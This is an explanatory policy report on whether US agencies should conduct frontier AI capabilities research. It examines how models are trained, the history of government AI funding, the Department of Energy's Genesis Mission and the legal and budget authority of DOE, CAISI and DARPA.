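# Whether government agencies should conduct frontier AI capabilities research

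## Frontier AI research and the ways a government can take part

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A general-purpose system can write software, summarise a contract and answer questions about medicine, whereas older AI systems mostly did one job each. Private companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and Alibaba and DeepSeek in China build almost all frontier systems. Some people now propose that public agencies do their own capabilities research, which is work meant to make AI systems able to do more, such as devising new training methods or carrying out larger training runs.

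An agency can legally conduct frontier AI capabilities research only if a legislature has given it the powers and money to do so. Whether it should is a separate question, which depends on what the public would gain, whether the agency could do the work well, and what dangers the work would create. An agency may have clear authority for a project that would waste its money, or lack authority for one with good reasons behind it.

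Neither question can be answered well for "AI research" in general, because the phrase covers everything from a graduate student's grant to a training run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

### How developers make a frontier model

An AI model of this kind is a very large file of numbers, called weights. A computer combines the weights with a piece of text to work out what text should come next. Anyone who has the weights can run the model.

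The leading companies publish little about how they develop their models. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose training code, dataset sizes or training time for several of their largest systems. The fullest recent account comes from the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, which is somewhat behind the leading companies. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), the team released six models together with the data, code and logs behind them. The largest has about 375 billion weights, which take up 758 gigabytes.

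Pretraining gives a model most of its knowledge. At each step, the model predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one) in a batch of text, and the chips adjust its weights slightly to reduce the error. For the largest K2-Horizon model, each batch held about 34 million tokens, and the team ran 450,000 steps, for 15.1 trillion tokens in all. People measure a run's size by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. A common rule of thumb estimates this at six operations per token for every weight in use. This model uses only about 23.6 billion of its weights for any one token, so the estimate is roughly 2 × 10²⁴ operations.

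Midtraining continues the same exercise on a smaller, more carefully chosen body of text, about 1.9 trillion tokens here. It also increases the amount of text the model can take in at once. Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026) write in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* that frontier models now include this stage, but that developers have published little about how they build it.

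In post-training, the developer improves the model at particular kinds of task. The K2 Team made five specialist copies of its largest model, one each for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning and instruction following. Each copy attempted tasks in a test environment, a checking program scored the results, and training adjusted the copy's weights to make successful approaches more likely. The team then merged the copies into one model and trained it further on worked demonstrations.

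Most of the research comes before the final run described above. To choose a batch size, for example, the K2 Team trained much smaller models at two batch sizes with nine learning rates each (the learning rate sets how far each step moves the weights). The results led the team to halve the batch size it had planned for the large model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which roughly 10 percent went to final runs. They put the share at about 23 percent for MiniMax and 12 percent for Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers. The estimates cover only three companies and have wide error bars, but final runs are the smaller part of the spending in each case, so a government that budgeted for one training run would cover only a fraction of the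 work.

The stages of training need different resources. Pretraining uses most of the chips and electricity in a run. The K2 Team used Nvidia chips rated at 700 watts each, so a thousand of them need 0.7 megawatts, excluding cooling and the rest of the server. Stanford HAI describes leading models that train for more than 100 days on tens of trillions of tokens. Pretraining also uses the most text, and public text no longer supplies all of it. For K2-Horizon, the team used other AI models to produce about 10 trillion tokens. Post-training is shorter, at 13.3 days for the largest K2-Horizon model, but someone has to build the tasks, environments and checking programs.

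Staff matter throughout, and a new laboratory cannot buy their judgement along with its chips. At one point in the large K2-Horizon run, the prediction error jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The run restarted from a recent saved copy, but the error jumped again at nearly the same place in five of the six attempts that got that far. The team got past that point only by returning to a copy about 3,500 steps older. It went back to an older copy in this way 40 times during pretraining. Its software is designed to leave repeated failures for an engineer to judge.

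### Capabilities, safety, evaluation and use

Besides capabilities research, an agency might do safety research, which aims to make AI systems reliable, controllable and hard to misuse. It might do evaluation, which means testing what a model can do and how it behaves. Or it might use an existing model for tasks such as processing tax forms or forecasting the weather.

Training a model does not by itself make a project capabilities research. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) trained models from scratch to study how writing about AI in the training text affects a model's later conduct. Each model had 6.9 billion weights and cost about $35,000. The models were far too small to advance the frontier, and the purpose was to understand a safety problem.

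The harder cases are those where one piece of work serves two purposes. Suppose an agency wants to know whether a model could help someone break into a power company's computers. If the model refuses a direct request, that shows only that the developer trained it to refuse, so the testers have to draw the skill out by giving the model tools, allowing it many attempts, and perhaps training it further on similar problems. If they succeed, they have both measured a danger and developed a working method for producing it.

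Instruction following is a less alarming example. A model that does what its user asks, and stops when told to, is easier to control, so methods that achieve this count as safety research. They also make the model a much better product. The K2 Team lists instruction following among the capabilities it set out to train, along with coding and reasoning.

A programme's label is a poor guide to the work it involves, and a single programme can combine several kinds. The US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission, for example, both uses AI in science and trains new scientific models. A legislator learns more by asking what new models a programme will produce, how capable they will be, and who will hold the weights.

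### From public money to company laboratories

Government paid for most AI research in the United States for about three decades, although it did not start the field. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) traces the field's beginnings to researchers at Bell Laboratories, IBM and a few universities, and to a $7,500 grant from the Rockefeller Foundation for a summer workshop at Dartmouth in 1956. The Air Force and the Navy supported some early projects. Government funding grew in 1962, when the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) opened an office for computing research and began to fund large groups at MIT, what is now Carnegie Mellon University, and Stanford.

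ARPA gave these groups considerable freedom at first. One MIT project spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI, with few specific objectives. In 1969, during the Vietnam War, Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which limited the Defense Department to basic research with direct military use. After that, programme managers had to justify AI work by its usefulness to the armed services.

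The largest of these efforts was the Strategic Computing Initiative. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) reports that DARPA spent an extra $1 billion on it between 1983 and 1993, aiming to achieve machine intelligence. DARPA's director won support for the plan partly by appealing to Congress's worries about Japanese competition in computing. The agency chose three applications to interest the armed services: an assistant for Air Force pilots, a self-driving vehicle for the Army and a battle-management system for the Navy. About 60 percent of the money went to industry.

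DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative did not produce machine intelligence. Contractors had trouble meeting the milestones, and by the end DARPA had redirected the effort towards high-performance computing in general, where Roland and Shiman credit it with real technical successes. The National Research Council looks at DARPA's AI funding as a whole and calls the returns enormous. It gives the example of a leading commercial dictation program of the 1990s, which grew out of a speech-recognition project that DARPA had cut off in the 1970s because many people there thought it had failed. The Council's assessment should be read with some caution because it relied largely on published accounts and on interviews with leaders of AI research centres, the kind of institution that had received the money. Still, the two assessments are compatible, since DARPA's patient funding of many groups produced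 benefits that nobody had planned, even though its ten-year plan fell short of its one grand goal.

Perhaps more important for this question, ARPA mostly paid university and company researchers to do the work, choosing whom to fund and for what. Its record is therefore good evidence about how well government can fund AI research, but much weaker evidence about how well it can build AI itself.

Companies came to dominate frontier AI research in the 2010s, once deep learning had become the leading method. Deep learning improves as developers add data and computing power, and companies had more of both. Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI research?* reports that industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11 percent in 2010 to 96 percent in 2021, and that by 2021 its image-recognition models were on average 29 times the size of academic ones.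 It also reports that companies hired 21 percent of new AI PhDs in 2004 and nearly 70 percent in 2020. These shifts reflected a difference in spending. US federal agencies put about $1.5 billion into AI in 2021, while Google had spent about as much in 2019 on a single laboratory, DeepMind.

Companies do basic research in AI as well as building products, and public laboratories have not kept the leading part they might have had if universities did the basic research, as they do in many sciences. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, in 2017, and companies put it into their own models almost at once.

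Industry has since kept its lead, producing over 90 percent of the notable models of 2025 in the count used by Stanford HAI, a hand-picked list that does not cover every model. Spending has also moved further beyond ordinary research budgets. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing for 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*.

### Seven forms of state participation

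Training a model is one of several ways a government can take part in frontier AI research. These ways appear below from least to most involved.

1. Funding outside research. The state pays universities or companies, and they do the work. ARPA did this. So do China's government guidance funds, which have put an estimated $184 billion into Chinese AI firms since 2000, as Quartz reports.
2. Supplying land or compute. The state lets a developer build a data centre on public land, or gives researchers time on public computers. A US task force proposed $2.6 billion over six years for a National AI Research Resource of the latter kind, a sum that Brookings calls modest beside what industry spends. Canada's public computing platform has been able to meet only about 20 percent of academic demand for AI chips.
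3. Buying models. The government becomes a customer. A large order may influence what a company builds, but the company still trains the model and keeps the weights.
4. Testing models. Public experts examine systems that companies have built. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) do this.
5. Developing models with a company. The agency contributes data, computing power or staff and shares in decisions about what to train. A contract has to settle who holds the weights and who may use them.
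6. Training its own models. The agency runs the project and controls the result, either with its own employees or through a contractor, which is how most US national laboratories operate.
7. Taking over companies. The state acquires developers or directs their work. At the extreme this becomes a centralised project, a single government-directed effort that replaces or absorbs a country's separate frontier developers.

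These forms are ordered by how much the state takes part in the work and in decisions about it. The Chinese funds show that cost does not follow the same order. The middle of the order is debatable, since a government that provides a great deal of computing power may advance the frontier more than one that buys a few licences. Governments also combine the forms. The clearest division is between testing and joint development, where the agency starts helping to decide what to train, a decision that other organisations make in the earlier forms. The agency therefore takes on responsibility for whatever capabilities the model turns out to have.

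Someone can reject the later items on the list and also oppose leaving the work to companies. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compare a US national project with continued private development under light regulation. They judge both unacceptably dangerous because they think nobody yet knows how to control systems much more capable than people. They want governments to build the means to halt frontier development by international agreement. Many people would dispute their estimate of the danger, but if it is right, it is as strong a reason to oppose an agency's training run as a company's.

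## Establishing what an agency would do: the Genesis Mission as an example

The Genesis Mission is a US government programme to speed up scientific research with AI. President Trump launched it by executive order on November 24, 2025, and put the Department of Energy (DOE) in charge. DOE owns 17 national laboratories, runs several very large supercomputers and maintains the country's nuclear weapons. By November 2026, about 15 agencies had joined and committed more than $5 billion (Wilkinson, 2026, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*). That is a lot for a science programme, but about a tenth of what OpenAI alone has committed to computing for 2026.

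Officials have compared the mission to the Manhattan Project, and since October 2026 DOE has described its work as "Super Intelligence". Whether DOE is doing frontier capabilities research depends on what each part of the programme does, not on these labels. The mission includes almost every form of state participation short of taking over companies.

### What the executive order requires

*Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), Trump's order in the Federal Register, sets up a national effort to speed up the use of AI in scientific discovery. This aim is more modest than the "race for global technology dominance" in AI that the order opens with.

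Most of the order concerns a shared platform. The Secretary of Energy must, as far as practicable, bring together scientific datasets, tools for automated experiments, and supercomputers and secure cloud systems that can support large-scale model training. The platform must also offer AI agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out multi-step tasks, and "domain-specific foundation models". These foundation models learn from a large body of data in a particular field, such as chemistry, and serve as a base for many uses.

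The order gave DOE 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges, 90 days to identify the available computers, and 270 days to try to demonstrate an early version of the platform on at least one challenge. DOE must also report to the president every year and set policies on who owns and may license what its partners develop. All of this depends on funding from Congress.

The order does not require DOE to train a general-purpose model, let alone one that beats the best company models, but it does not rule this out either. Its opening section mentions faster "AI development" as well as use, and computers that can train a large chemistry model can train a large general one. Whether the mission includes such training therefore depends on what DOE has done with the order.

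### What DOE had built a year later

DOE began with the platform, announcing more than $320 million in awards in December 2025 (insideHPC, *DOE Awards $320M for Genesis Mission, AI for Science*, 2025). Part of the money went to the American Science Cloud, which will host AI models and scientific data and distribute them to researchers. Most of the funded projects were at national laboratories. *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025) lists $30 million for Argonne National Laboratory.

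DOE demonstrated the platform in Washington on July 22, 2026, about a month before the order's deadline. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* describes a pre-recorded video that played after several delays and left some of the audience a little disappointed. In the video, a researcher signs in once to reach laboratory datasets, simulation agents and other tools. A recording is weak evidence of how well a system works, although staff from several laboratories confirmed that they had built parts of the platform.

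The platform's Model Access Gateway gives researchers access to frontier models. A researcher picks a model, receives a digital key and starts work without a separate purchase. The researchers are using frontier AI, and the companies contribute some of the access. Wilkinson puts industry's commitments to the mission at $2.5 billion in computing, model access, tokens and other help. Google's share includes $40 million in tokens and cloud credits, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP).

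This kind of access can be fragile. Anthropic was among the mission's first industry partners, but it got into a dispute with the Department of Defense in February 2026. FedScoop's *Energy Department sets up $293M funding opportunity for Genesis Mission teams* reported that by March the company was no longer listed as a partner on the mission's website, and DOE was reviewing all its uses of Anthropic technology.

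The laboratories also build their own models. The Department of Energy's April 2026 factsheet, *Genesis Mission Models Team*, describes a group that draws on all 17 laboratories. The group trains foundation models for materials, chemistry, physics and biology, as well as surrogates, which are fast models that imitate slow scientific simulations. It also builds agents on top of the best reasoning models from US companies and tests models for scientific validity and safety.

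The same factsheet lists "tuned frontier reasoning models", which a legislator should ask about first. Tuning a model means continuing its training on chosen material. Laboratory staff who train a company's best model on decades of physics data and make it better at physics than any earlier system are doing frontier capabilities research, even if only in one subject. Teaching the model DOE's file formats and terminology would not count. DOE does not say in the factsheet which models it tunes, how much training it does, or whether the weights are stored on its own computers or the company's.

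Even less is public about the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of DOE responsible for nuclear weapons. IFP, a Washington think tank, reports that a 2025 law gave NNSA $115 million, compared with $150 million for DOE's civilian work on AI for science. IFP's summary of the mission's challenges includes better detection of nuclear threats and "deploying more and better nuclear weapons". The money is too little to keep up with a leading developer, but it could pay for a lot of tuning. Citizens cannot tell from public documents what kind of work this is, but members of Congress can ask about it in classified briefings.

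The most visible part of the mission is its research awards. MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS* reports that DOE received more than 5,000 proposals and chose 297 projects in the first year. DOE named 278 of them in July 2026. Universities lead 168 of those, DOE and NNSA laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits four, according to MeriTalk's *DOE Announces First 278 Genesis Mission Projects*. Most are Phase I awards, which give a small team $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months. Phase II awards fund larger teams for three years. The winning teams usually keep their inventions, and the government gets the right to use them. Most of this is publicly funded research done outside the agency, the form of participation that ARPA used from the 1960s, although DOE's own laboratories also compete for the awards.

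### Genesis-Science-1

On July 23, 2026, DOE and a small US company called Arcee AI announced Genesis-Science-1, the part of the mission that comes closest to a government language model. It will be open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run it. DOE has since made it the first entry in a wider Genesis Open Models Initiative, which other companies, universities and laboratories can join (Department of Energy, 2026).

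The announcement from Arcee AI (2026) is unusually clear about who does what. Arcee secures the computing power, curates the training data, pretrains and post-trains the model, and releases it. The national laboratories supply scientific material that has passed DOE's release review, such as measurements, simulation outputs and research software. They also define the tasks the model should learn, design the tests and check the results. Outside organisations can offer data, tasks and expertise through a website that Argonne hosts, and DOE controls the review that determines which offers are accepted.

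Much of the laboratories' contribution goes into what the partners call workbenches. A workbench reconstructs a real piece of research, with its code, data, logs, half-finished results and failures. The model might be given an old Fortran program and simulation runs with conflicting results, and have to decide which result to trust and what to run next. To succeed, it must take the work from plan to report, recover when a tool fails, and leave a record that another researcher can inspect. Approved tools run in an isolated environment, and the model gets no general access to DOE's systems. People approve decisions about safety, security, publication and the use of resources.

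The partners did not announce the model's size, cost or release date, and there was no sign by early December 2026 that they had released it or published results. It may still be in training, since selected contributors had to deliver pretraining data by late August and post-training material by mid-September, and DOE expects further rounds every three months.

The best available guide to how capable the model is likely to be is Arcee's previous large model, Trinity Large, which has about 400 billion weights and uses about 13 billion of them per token. Arcee trained it on 2,048 Nvidia chips over 33 days, according to The Decoder's *Arcee AI spent half its venture capital*, and the project cost about $20 million. A later version, trained to reason before it answers, came within two points of Claude Opus 4.6, then one of Anthropic's leading models, on one test of agent tasks. On GPQA Diamond,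 a set of very hard science questions that is more relevant to a model meant for scientists, it scored 76.3 and Opus scored 89.2.

Arcee's next model could be considerably stronger because the company has more money now. Investors valued it at more than $1 billion in September 2026, as Dina (2026) reports in *Arcee AI raises Series B at a $1bn+ valuation*. But Arcee would still have to overtake companies that spend hundreds of times as much. Its model will most likely be behind the frontier in general but perhaps very good at particular laboratory tasks, since few other developers have trained on anything like the workbenches.

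Genesis-Science-1 is therefore capabilities research, because the partners are training a new model to do things that existing models do badly, but it is probably not frontier capabilities research. It counts as joint development with a company, although DOE's part is lighter than that may suggest, since Arcee trains the model and finds the computers. But the laboratories choose the tasks and tests, which determine what the model becomes good at.

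The project could still affect the frontier indirectly. Arcee and DOE plan to publish some of the workbenches along with the weights, and leading developers could use those workbenches in their own post-training. IFP notes that members of the mission's industry consortium, including OpenAI, also expect access to DOE's data and expertise in return for their contributions. So DOE might advance frontier capabilities more by sharing its scientific material than through any model it helps build.

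### "Super Intelligence" in the October 2026 awards

In AI research, superintelligence usually means a system that far surpasses people at nearly every intellectual task. DOE promised discoveries "with Super Intelligence (SI)" when it announced 12 Phase II awards worth $159 million on October 8, 2026. A reader who took the term in its usual sense would conclude that DOE had begun work on the most powerful and dangerous kind of AI.

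The project descriptions do not support that reading. DOE has changed the label without any visible change in the work. In the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026), "SI" mostly appears where DOE would have written "AI" a year earlier, and several of the project titles still say "AI". DOE used the new term on the same day for a graduate fellowship, according to The Vanguard USA's *DOE picks 67 early career scientists for $96M in awards*. Black Engineer's *2026 Futurist Awards Spotlight DOE's Genesis Mission* describes the partners' $2.5 billion as "superintelligence tools and computing resources", although Wilkinson describes the same sum as computing, model access and tokens.

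The projects themselves apply AI to particular scientific problems:

- Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a private company, will build a virtual copy of its experimental fusion device. The Vanguard USA's *DOE funds 12 Genesis Mission Phase II projects with $159M* explains that the team will train surrogates fast enough for operators to use when planning the next run.
- The University of Illinois will use language models of chemistry to propose molecules that capture rare-earth elements, and laboratory experiments will test the proposals.
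- MIT will use AI to speed up supercomputer calculations about fundamental particles.
- Northeastern University will develop an assistant that helps staff tune a machine for separating rare isotopes.

A better fusion surrogate will not write better software or answer medical questions. Argonne's AI4HPC is the Phase II project nearest to general capabilities. ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects* describes it as AI for developing, optimising and verifying supercomputer software. Good results could carry over, because writing and checking code is a general skill and AI training also runs on supercomputers, but the project's stated subject is scientific software.

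Among the smaller awards, a project at the University of Wisconsin–Madison comes closest to research on AI itself. UW–Madison reports that Mariel Pettee's team will study how large models can learn from several areas of physics at once and connect what they learn. A finding about how models transfer knowledge between subjects could interest any developer. The award is worth at most $750,000, less than 4% of what Arcee spent on Trinity Large.

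The awards are only partial evidence of what the mission does. DOE released little about most of the first 278 projects beyond their titles, so an unusual one could have escaped notice. The teams also get computing time and model access through the platform, so they can do more than the cash alone would allow. Still, the sums and the descriptions suggest that the mission is meant to apply AI to science and engineering, and Darío Gil, the DOE under secretary who directs it, has said as much. In an interview for FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year*, he complained that people overlook that "it's AI for something".

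### The case for public work of this kind, and what it displaces

The case for the mission is strongest on data. DOE's particle accelerators and x-ray sources produce measurements that no company has. Brookhaven National Laboratory started the collection of protein structures that became the Protein Data Bank, according to IFP. Google DeepMind later used that collection to train AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and led to a Nobel Prize. NASA, which has joined the mission, holds more than 150 petabytes of data from its telescopes, satellites and other missions. Gil told Wilkinson that a huge amount of work remains before AI systems can use much of the government's data. A company has little reason to do that work if its competitors will benefit equally.

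Some problems also have no paying customer, or the government is the only one. IFP recommends that DOE concentrate on basic science, classified research and national coordination problems such as the electrical grid. It also expects that ordinary language models will not be enough for many of the mission's challenges, and that DOE will need specialised ones. The argument about missing customers does not fit every award. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, for example, hopes to sell fusion power and might have paid for its virtual copy itself.

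Open models have a separate justification. According to the Department of Energy's *About Genesis-Science-1*, a laboratory may need to adapt a model to a narrow field, run it on a closed network, or keep one version for years so that others can repeat its results. The dispute over Anthropic also shows why a laboratory might not want to depend on a single supplier. Mint's *The race to build an American alternative to cheap AI from China* reported in 2026 that the US had few open-weight developers outside Nvidia and the start-ups it backs, and that Chinese open models performed better. The main worry about open weights, which the article says Anthropic's chief executive has raised, is that people could misuse such models for cyber or biological attacks.

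IFP supports the mission but is wary of new models. It argues that companies have led in scientific AI so far, so DOE should ask what each new model would add before paying for it. That seems right. The arguments above support better data, specialised models and an open model good enough for laboratory work, but none of them requires the most capable general-purpose model. A supporter of frontier research at DOE would have to show that important public work cannot be done with the company models already on the gateway, and the mission's first year has not produced that evidence.

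Critics object that the money comes at the expense of other science. The administration's 2027 budget request would cut DOE's major Office of Science research programmes by $890 million, or 34 percent, according to the Association of American Universities (AAU). High-energy physics would fall from $431 million to $284 million. Advanced computing research would lose only about 1 percent, AIP reports. *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* (Liu, 2026) reports that Asad Ramzanali, a former White House science official, said the awards were a good thing to do but worried that they came alongside a proposed 55 percent cut to the National Science Foundation, which has funded basic AI research for decades.

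Such a change affected Farren Isaacs, who designs genomes at Yale. In January 2026 he learned that the government was ending the programme behind a grant he was trying to renew. *Trump administration launches $5B AI initiative aimed at advancing science* (Riddle, 2026) reports that he then won a Genesis award and called himself fortunate that his laboratory already developed AI methods. A biologist whose work had no use for AI would not have had that option.

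In an interview with Zhang (2026) for *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, Gil pushed back on reports that his office was diverting research funds to Genesis. He has also asked for more science funding overall, telling Axios for *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026) that the mission's survival depends on Congress appropriating more for research and development. Some figures support his denial. The Office of Science had an annual budget of $8.2 billion when Cho wrote about scientists' fears for *Science* in November 2025, and Black Engineer puts its funding a year later at $8.4 billion. DOE has also offered up to $400 million for foundational research in fiscal 2027, including nuclear and high-energy physics, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Opens $400M Office of Science Funding Call for FY 2027*.

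A steady total does not show whether Genesis has displaced other science, because money can move within it. IFP reports that most of the mission's funding comes out of DOE's regular annual budget, and that most of the challenges grew out of projects the laboratories already had. Some of the apparent diversion is therefore old work under a new name, which makes both the damage to other science and the new effort smaller than they look. As of late November 2026, the large cuts were only a request, because Congress had not passed a budget for 2027. The request is good evidence of what the administration wants, but weaker evidence of what Genesis has displaced so far.

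The table below sorts the mission's parts by form of participation, as they stood in early December 2026.

| Component | What the government does | Form of participation | Frontier capabilities research? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 297 research projects | Pays universities, laboratories, companies and nonprofits to apply AI to scientific problems | Mostly funding outside research; laboratories lead some projects | No, judging by the published descriptions |
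| Shared platform and American Science Cloud | Gives researchers computing, data and tools | Supplying compute | No, though the computers could support large training runs |
| Model Access Gateway | Gives researchers access to company models, partly through donated credits | Buying models | No |
| Testing by the models team | Checks models for scientific validity and safety | Testing models | No |
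| Domain models and surrogates | Trains models for single fields such as chemistry | Training its own models | No, because the models are not general-purpose |
| Tuned frontier reasoning models | Adapts company models for DOE and NNSA | Developing models with a company | Possibly; it depends on how much training DOE does and what the models gain |
| Genesis-Science-1 | Supplies data, tasks and checks while Arcee trains the model | Developing models with a company | Capabilities research, but probably below the frontier |
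| Classified work at NNSA | Uses and tunes models for nuclear security; few details are public | Unclear | Unknown |

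## Checking that the agency has legal authority and money

A US agency has only the powers Congress has given it, and the Constitution forbids taking money from the Treasury without an appropriation. An agency therefore needs a statute that covers the research and an appropriation that pays for it. It can easily have one without the other, because Congress often authorises a programme and then gives it little or no money. Few lawyers would question DOE's power to apply AI to science, which is most of the Genesis Mission, but its authority to train a general-purpose frontier model is less clear.

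### What the law requires

The Purpose Statute (31 U.S.C. 1301) limits each appropriation to the purposes for which Congress made it. Congress cannot list every purchase in advance, so the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, also allows "necessary expenses". An expense qualifies if it contributes directly enough to the purpose of the appropriation, no law forbids it, and no other appropriation covers it. For example, an appropriation for fusion research can pay for a model that predicts how hot plasma behaves, even if the law doesn't mention AI. A general-purpose model would be much harder to justify under that appropriation because most of its capabilities are unrelated to fusion.

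The Antideficiency Act (31 U.S.C. 1341) forbids officials to commit more than an appropriation contains, or to commit money before Congress has appropriated it, unless another law allows it. AI developers reserve chips and electricity years ahead, but an agency with one year's money generally cannot promise a cloud company five years of payments. An official who knowingly breaks the act can go to prison for up to two years, although prosecutors appear never to have convicted anyone. The usual consequence is a report to the president and Congress.

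An agency also may not add outside money to its appropriation unless a statute allows it. If a company gives an agency cash, the agency must normally deposit it in the Treasury (31 U.S.C. 3302). Without this rule, an agency could seek money elsewhere for work that Congress had refused to fund.

An executive order can tell an agency which of its existing powers to use and set priorities and deadlines. It cannot appropriate money or give the agency a power that no statute contains, even when its language suggests otherwise. The Genesis order could put DOE in charge of the mission, but DOE still had to find the money in its existing accounts or ask Congress for more.

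Courts rarely settle these questions, because taxpayers generally cannot sue just because they object to how money is spent. GAO, inspectors general and the appropriations committees do most of the enforcement. An agency can therefore rely on a doubtful legal theory for years if Congress tolerates it. A legislator with doubts should ask for the agency's written legal opinion before the work starts.

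### Whether DOE, CAISI or DARPA could train a frontier model

DOE has the best claim of any civilian agency to legal authority for frontier AI capabilities research. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 directs the energy secretary to run a research programme that advances AI tools, systems and capabilities (15 U.S.C. 9461), which is close to a description of capabilities research. The main limit is that the work must be relevant to DOE's mission.

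Lawyers could disagree about how far that limit reaches. DOE could defend a frontier training run by arguing that its mission covers basic science, energy and nuclear security, and that scientists in all these fields need a general model that can read papers, write code and reason about unfamiliar problems. An opponent could reply that this argument would let DOE build almost anything a scientist might find useful, and that the research areas in the act mostly concern scientific data, simulation and computing. DOE probably has the better case if it can show which scientific work needs the model and why existing models are inadequate. It would struggle to defend a model meant mainly to outperform commercial products at office work.

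The 2020 act authorised specific sums for the programme only through fiscal 2025. The programme can still continue, since GAO accepts that Congress can fund work after such an authorisation expires. A pending House bill has a section on DOE's AI research programme, which would be an obvious place to settle whether the programme includes general-purpose models.

Congress has already explicitly funded some AI model-building. Section 50404 of the 2025 budget law required DOE to use its $150 million, available until the end of September 2026, to prepare scientific data for AI and to begin work on "self-improving" AI models for science and engineering. NNSA's $115 million from the same law remains available through fiscal 2029 and is listed under nuclear weapons activities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* (2026). NNSA could use that money to tune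 a model for weapons work, but it would be difficult to justify spending it on a general-purpose model.

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, almost certainly lacks the authority to conduct frontier capabilities research. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose AI statute (15 U.S.C. 278h-1) covers measurement, voluntary standards, guidance and datasets. CAISI can train a small model to find out whether a test works. It can probably also train a company's model further to find out what it can do, since that is a form of measurement. Lawyers could disagree about how much of this further training still counts as testing, but training a frontier model from scratch would be well outside the statute.

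CAISI does not have the money either. MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B ‘Minibus’ Funding Deal* reports that the fiscal 2026 agreement gave NIST $55 million for AI research, including up to $10 million to expand CAISI. Even the full $10 million is half of what Arcee spent on Trinity Large. The agreement also directed NIST to evaluate American and Chinese AI capabilities, which fits CAISI's existing role. The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends giving CAISI at least $84 million a year, but that money would be for understanding and responding to AI development, so it would not make CAISI a developer.

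The centre's history also shows how little an agency should rely on an executive order. The Commerce Department announced CAISI's predecessor, the AI Safety Institute, in November 2023, two days after President Biden issued an order on AI. Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The institute survived because its work was based on NIST's statutes, but Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) noted that its status was only temporary and urged Congress to authorise it permanently. A subtitle of a pending Senate bill appears to do so.

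DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has the broadest authority of the three. Under 10 U.S.C. 4001, the defence secretary may carry out research that relates to military needs or is "of potential interest" to the department. This standard is much looser than the Mansfield Amendment of 1969, which Congress relaxed a year later. A general-purpose model could help armed forces write software, plan supplies and analyse intelligence, so research on one would qualify fairly easily. An opponent could still argue that the work is unnecessary when companies already sell such models to the Pentagon.

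Money limits DARPA more than legal authority does. Its budget is roughly $4 billion a year, which Congress divides among named programmes. Defence appropriations acts normally require the Pentagon to notify Congress before it starts a new programme, and it needs approval from congressional committees to move large sums between programmes. DARPA has no laboratories of its own, so it would most likely pay a company or university to train the model, as it did with its earlier AI projects.

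### The dispute over Genesis money

In April 2026 the administration asked Congress for $1.2 billion in fiscal 2027 for DOE's new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum, which oversees Genesis. According to the Congressional Research Service, the money would have come from unspent balances of the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act, a 2021 law that funded transport, power grids and energy projects. DOE could set up the office without a new law, but it needed one to fund the office with the infrastructure money, because Congress had appropriated that money for other purposes.

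Congress sometimes approves such a move. Holland & Knight's *Congress Passes Fiscal Year 2026 Energy Funding Bill* (2026) lists $5.164 billion that Congress moved from the infrastructure law's balances to other DOE programmes, including $3.1 billion for nuclear reactors and $150 million for science. Trump signed that bill on January 23, 2026 (House Appropriations Committee, *Advancing American Strength*, 2026). The Genesis request used the same source of money, but this time the appropriators declined.

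The House Appropriations Committee approved its energy bill on April 22 without the transfer, and its report did not mention the new office. But the committee still named Genesis among the efforts that its proposed budget for DOE's Office of Science would support. That budget was $8.525 billion, more than the $7.139 billion the administration had requested. According to AGU (2026), a society of earth and space scientists, the committee also asked for more detail on the mission's cost and infrastructure needs. That is a reasonable request before creating a billion-dollar account.

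The Senate Appropriations Committee released its draft in November. Wilkinson reports that it recommended a ceiling of about $467.8 million for Genesis-related work across three DOE offices, and that both chambers had rejected the $1.2 billion request. The ceiling is about 39 percent of the request, but the two are only roughly comparable because the request was for one office. DOE could also spend less than the ceiling. The figure comes from the explanatory statement that accompanies the draft, and such statements are generally guidance unless the act itself makes them binding.

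DOE is operating under a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that keeps agencies at the previous year's funding levels, until midnight on December 11, 2026. Stopgaps normally forbid agencies to begin projects that had no money the year before. DOE can continue its existing Genesis work, but it would have difficulty defending a new frontier training programme as a continuation of that work. The fiscal 2026 spending agreement also barred agencies from moving funds to create programmes without congressional approval, according to MeriTalk.

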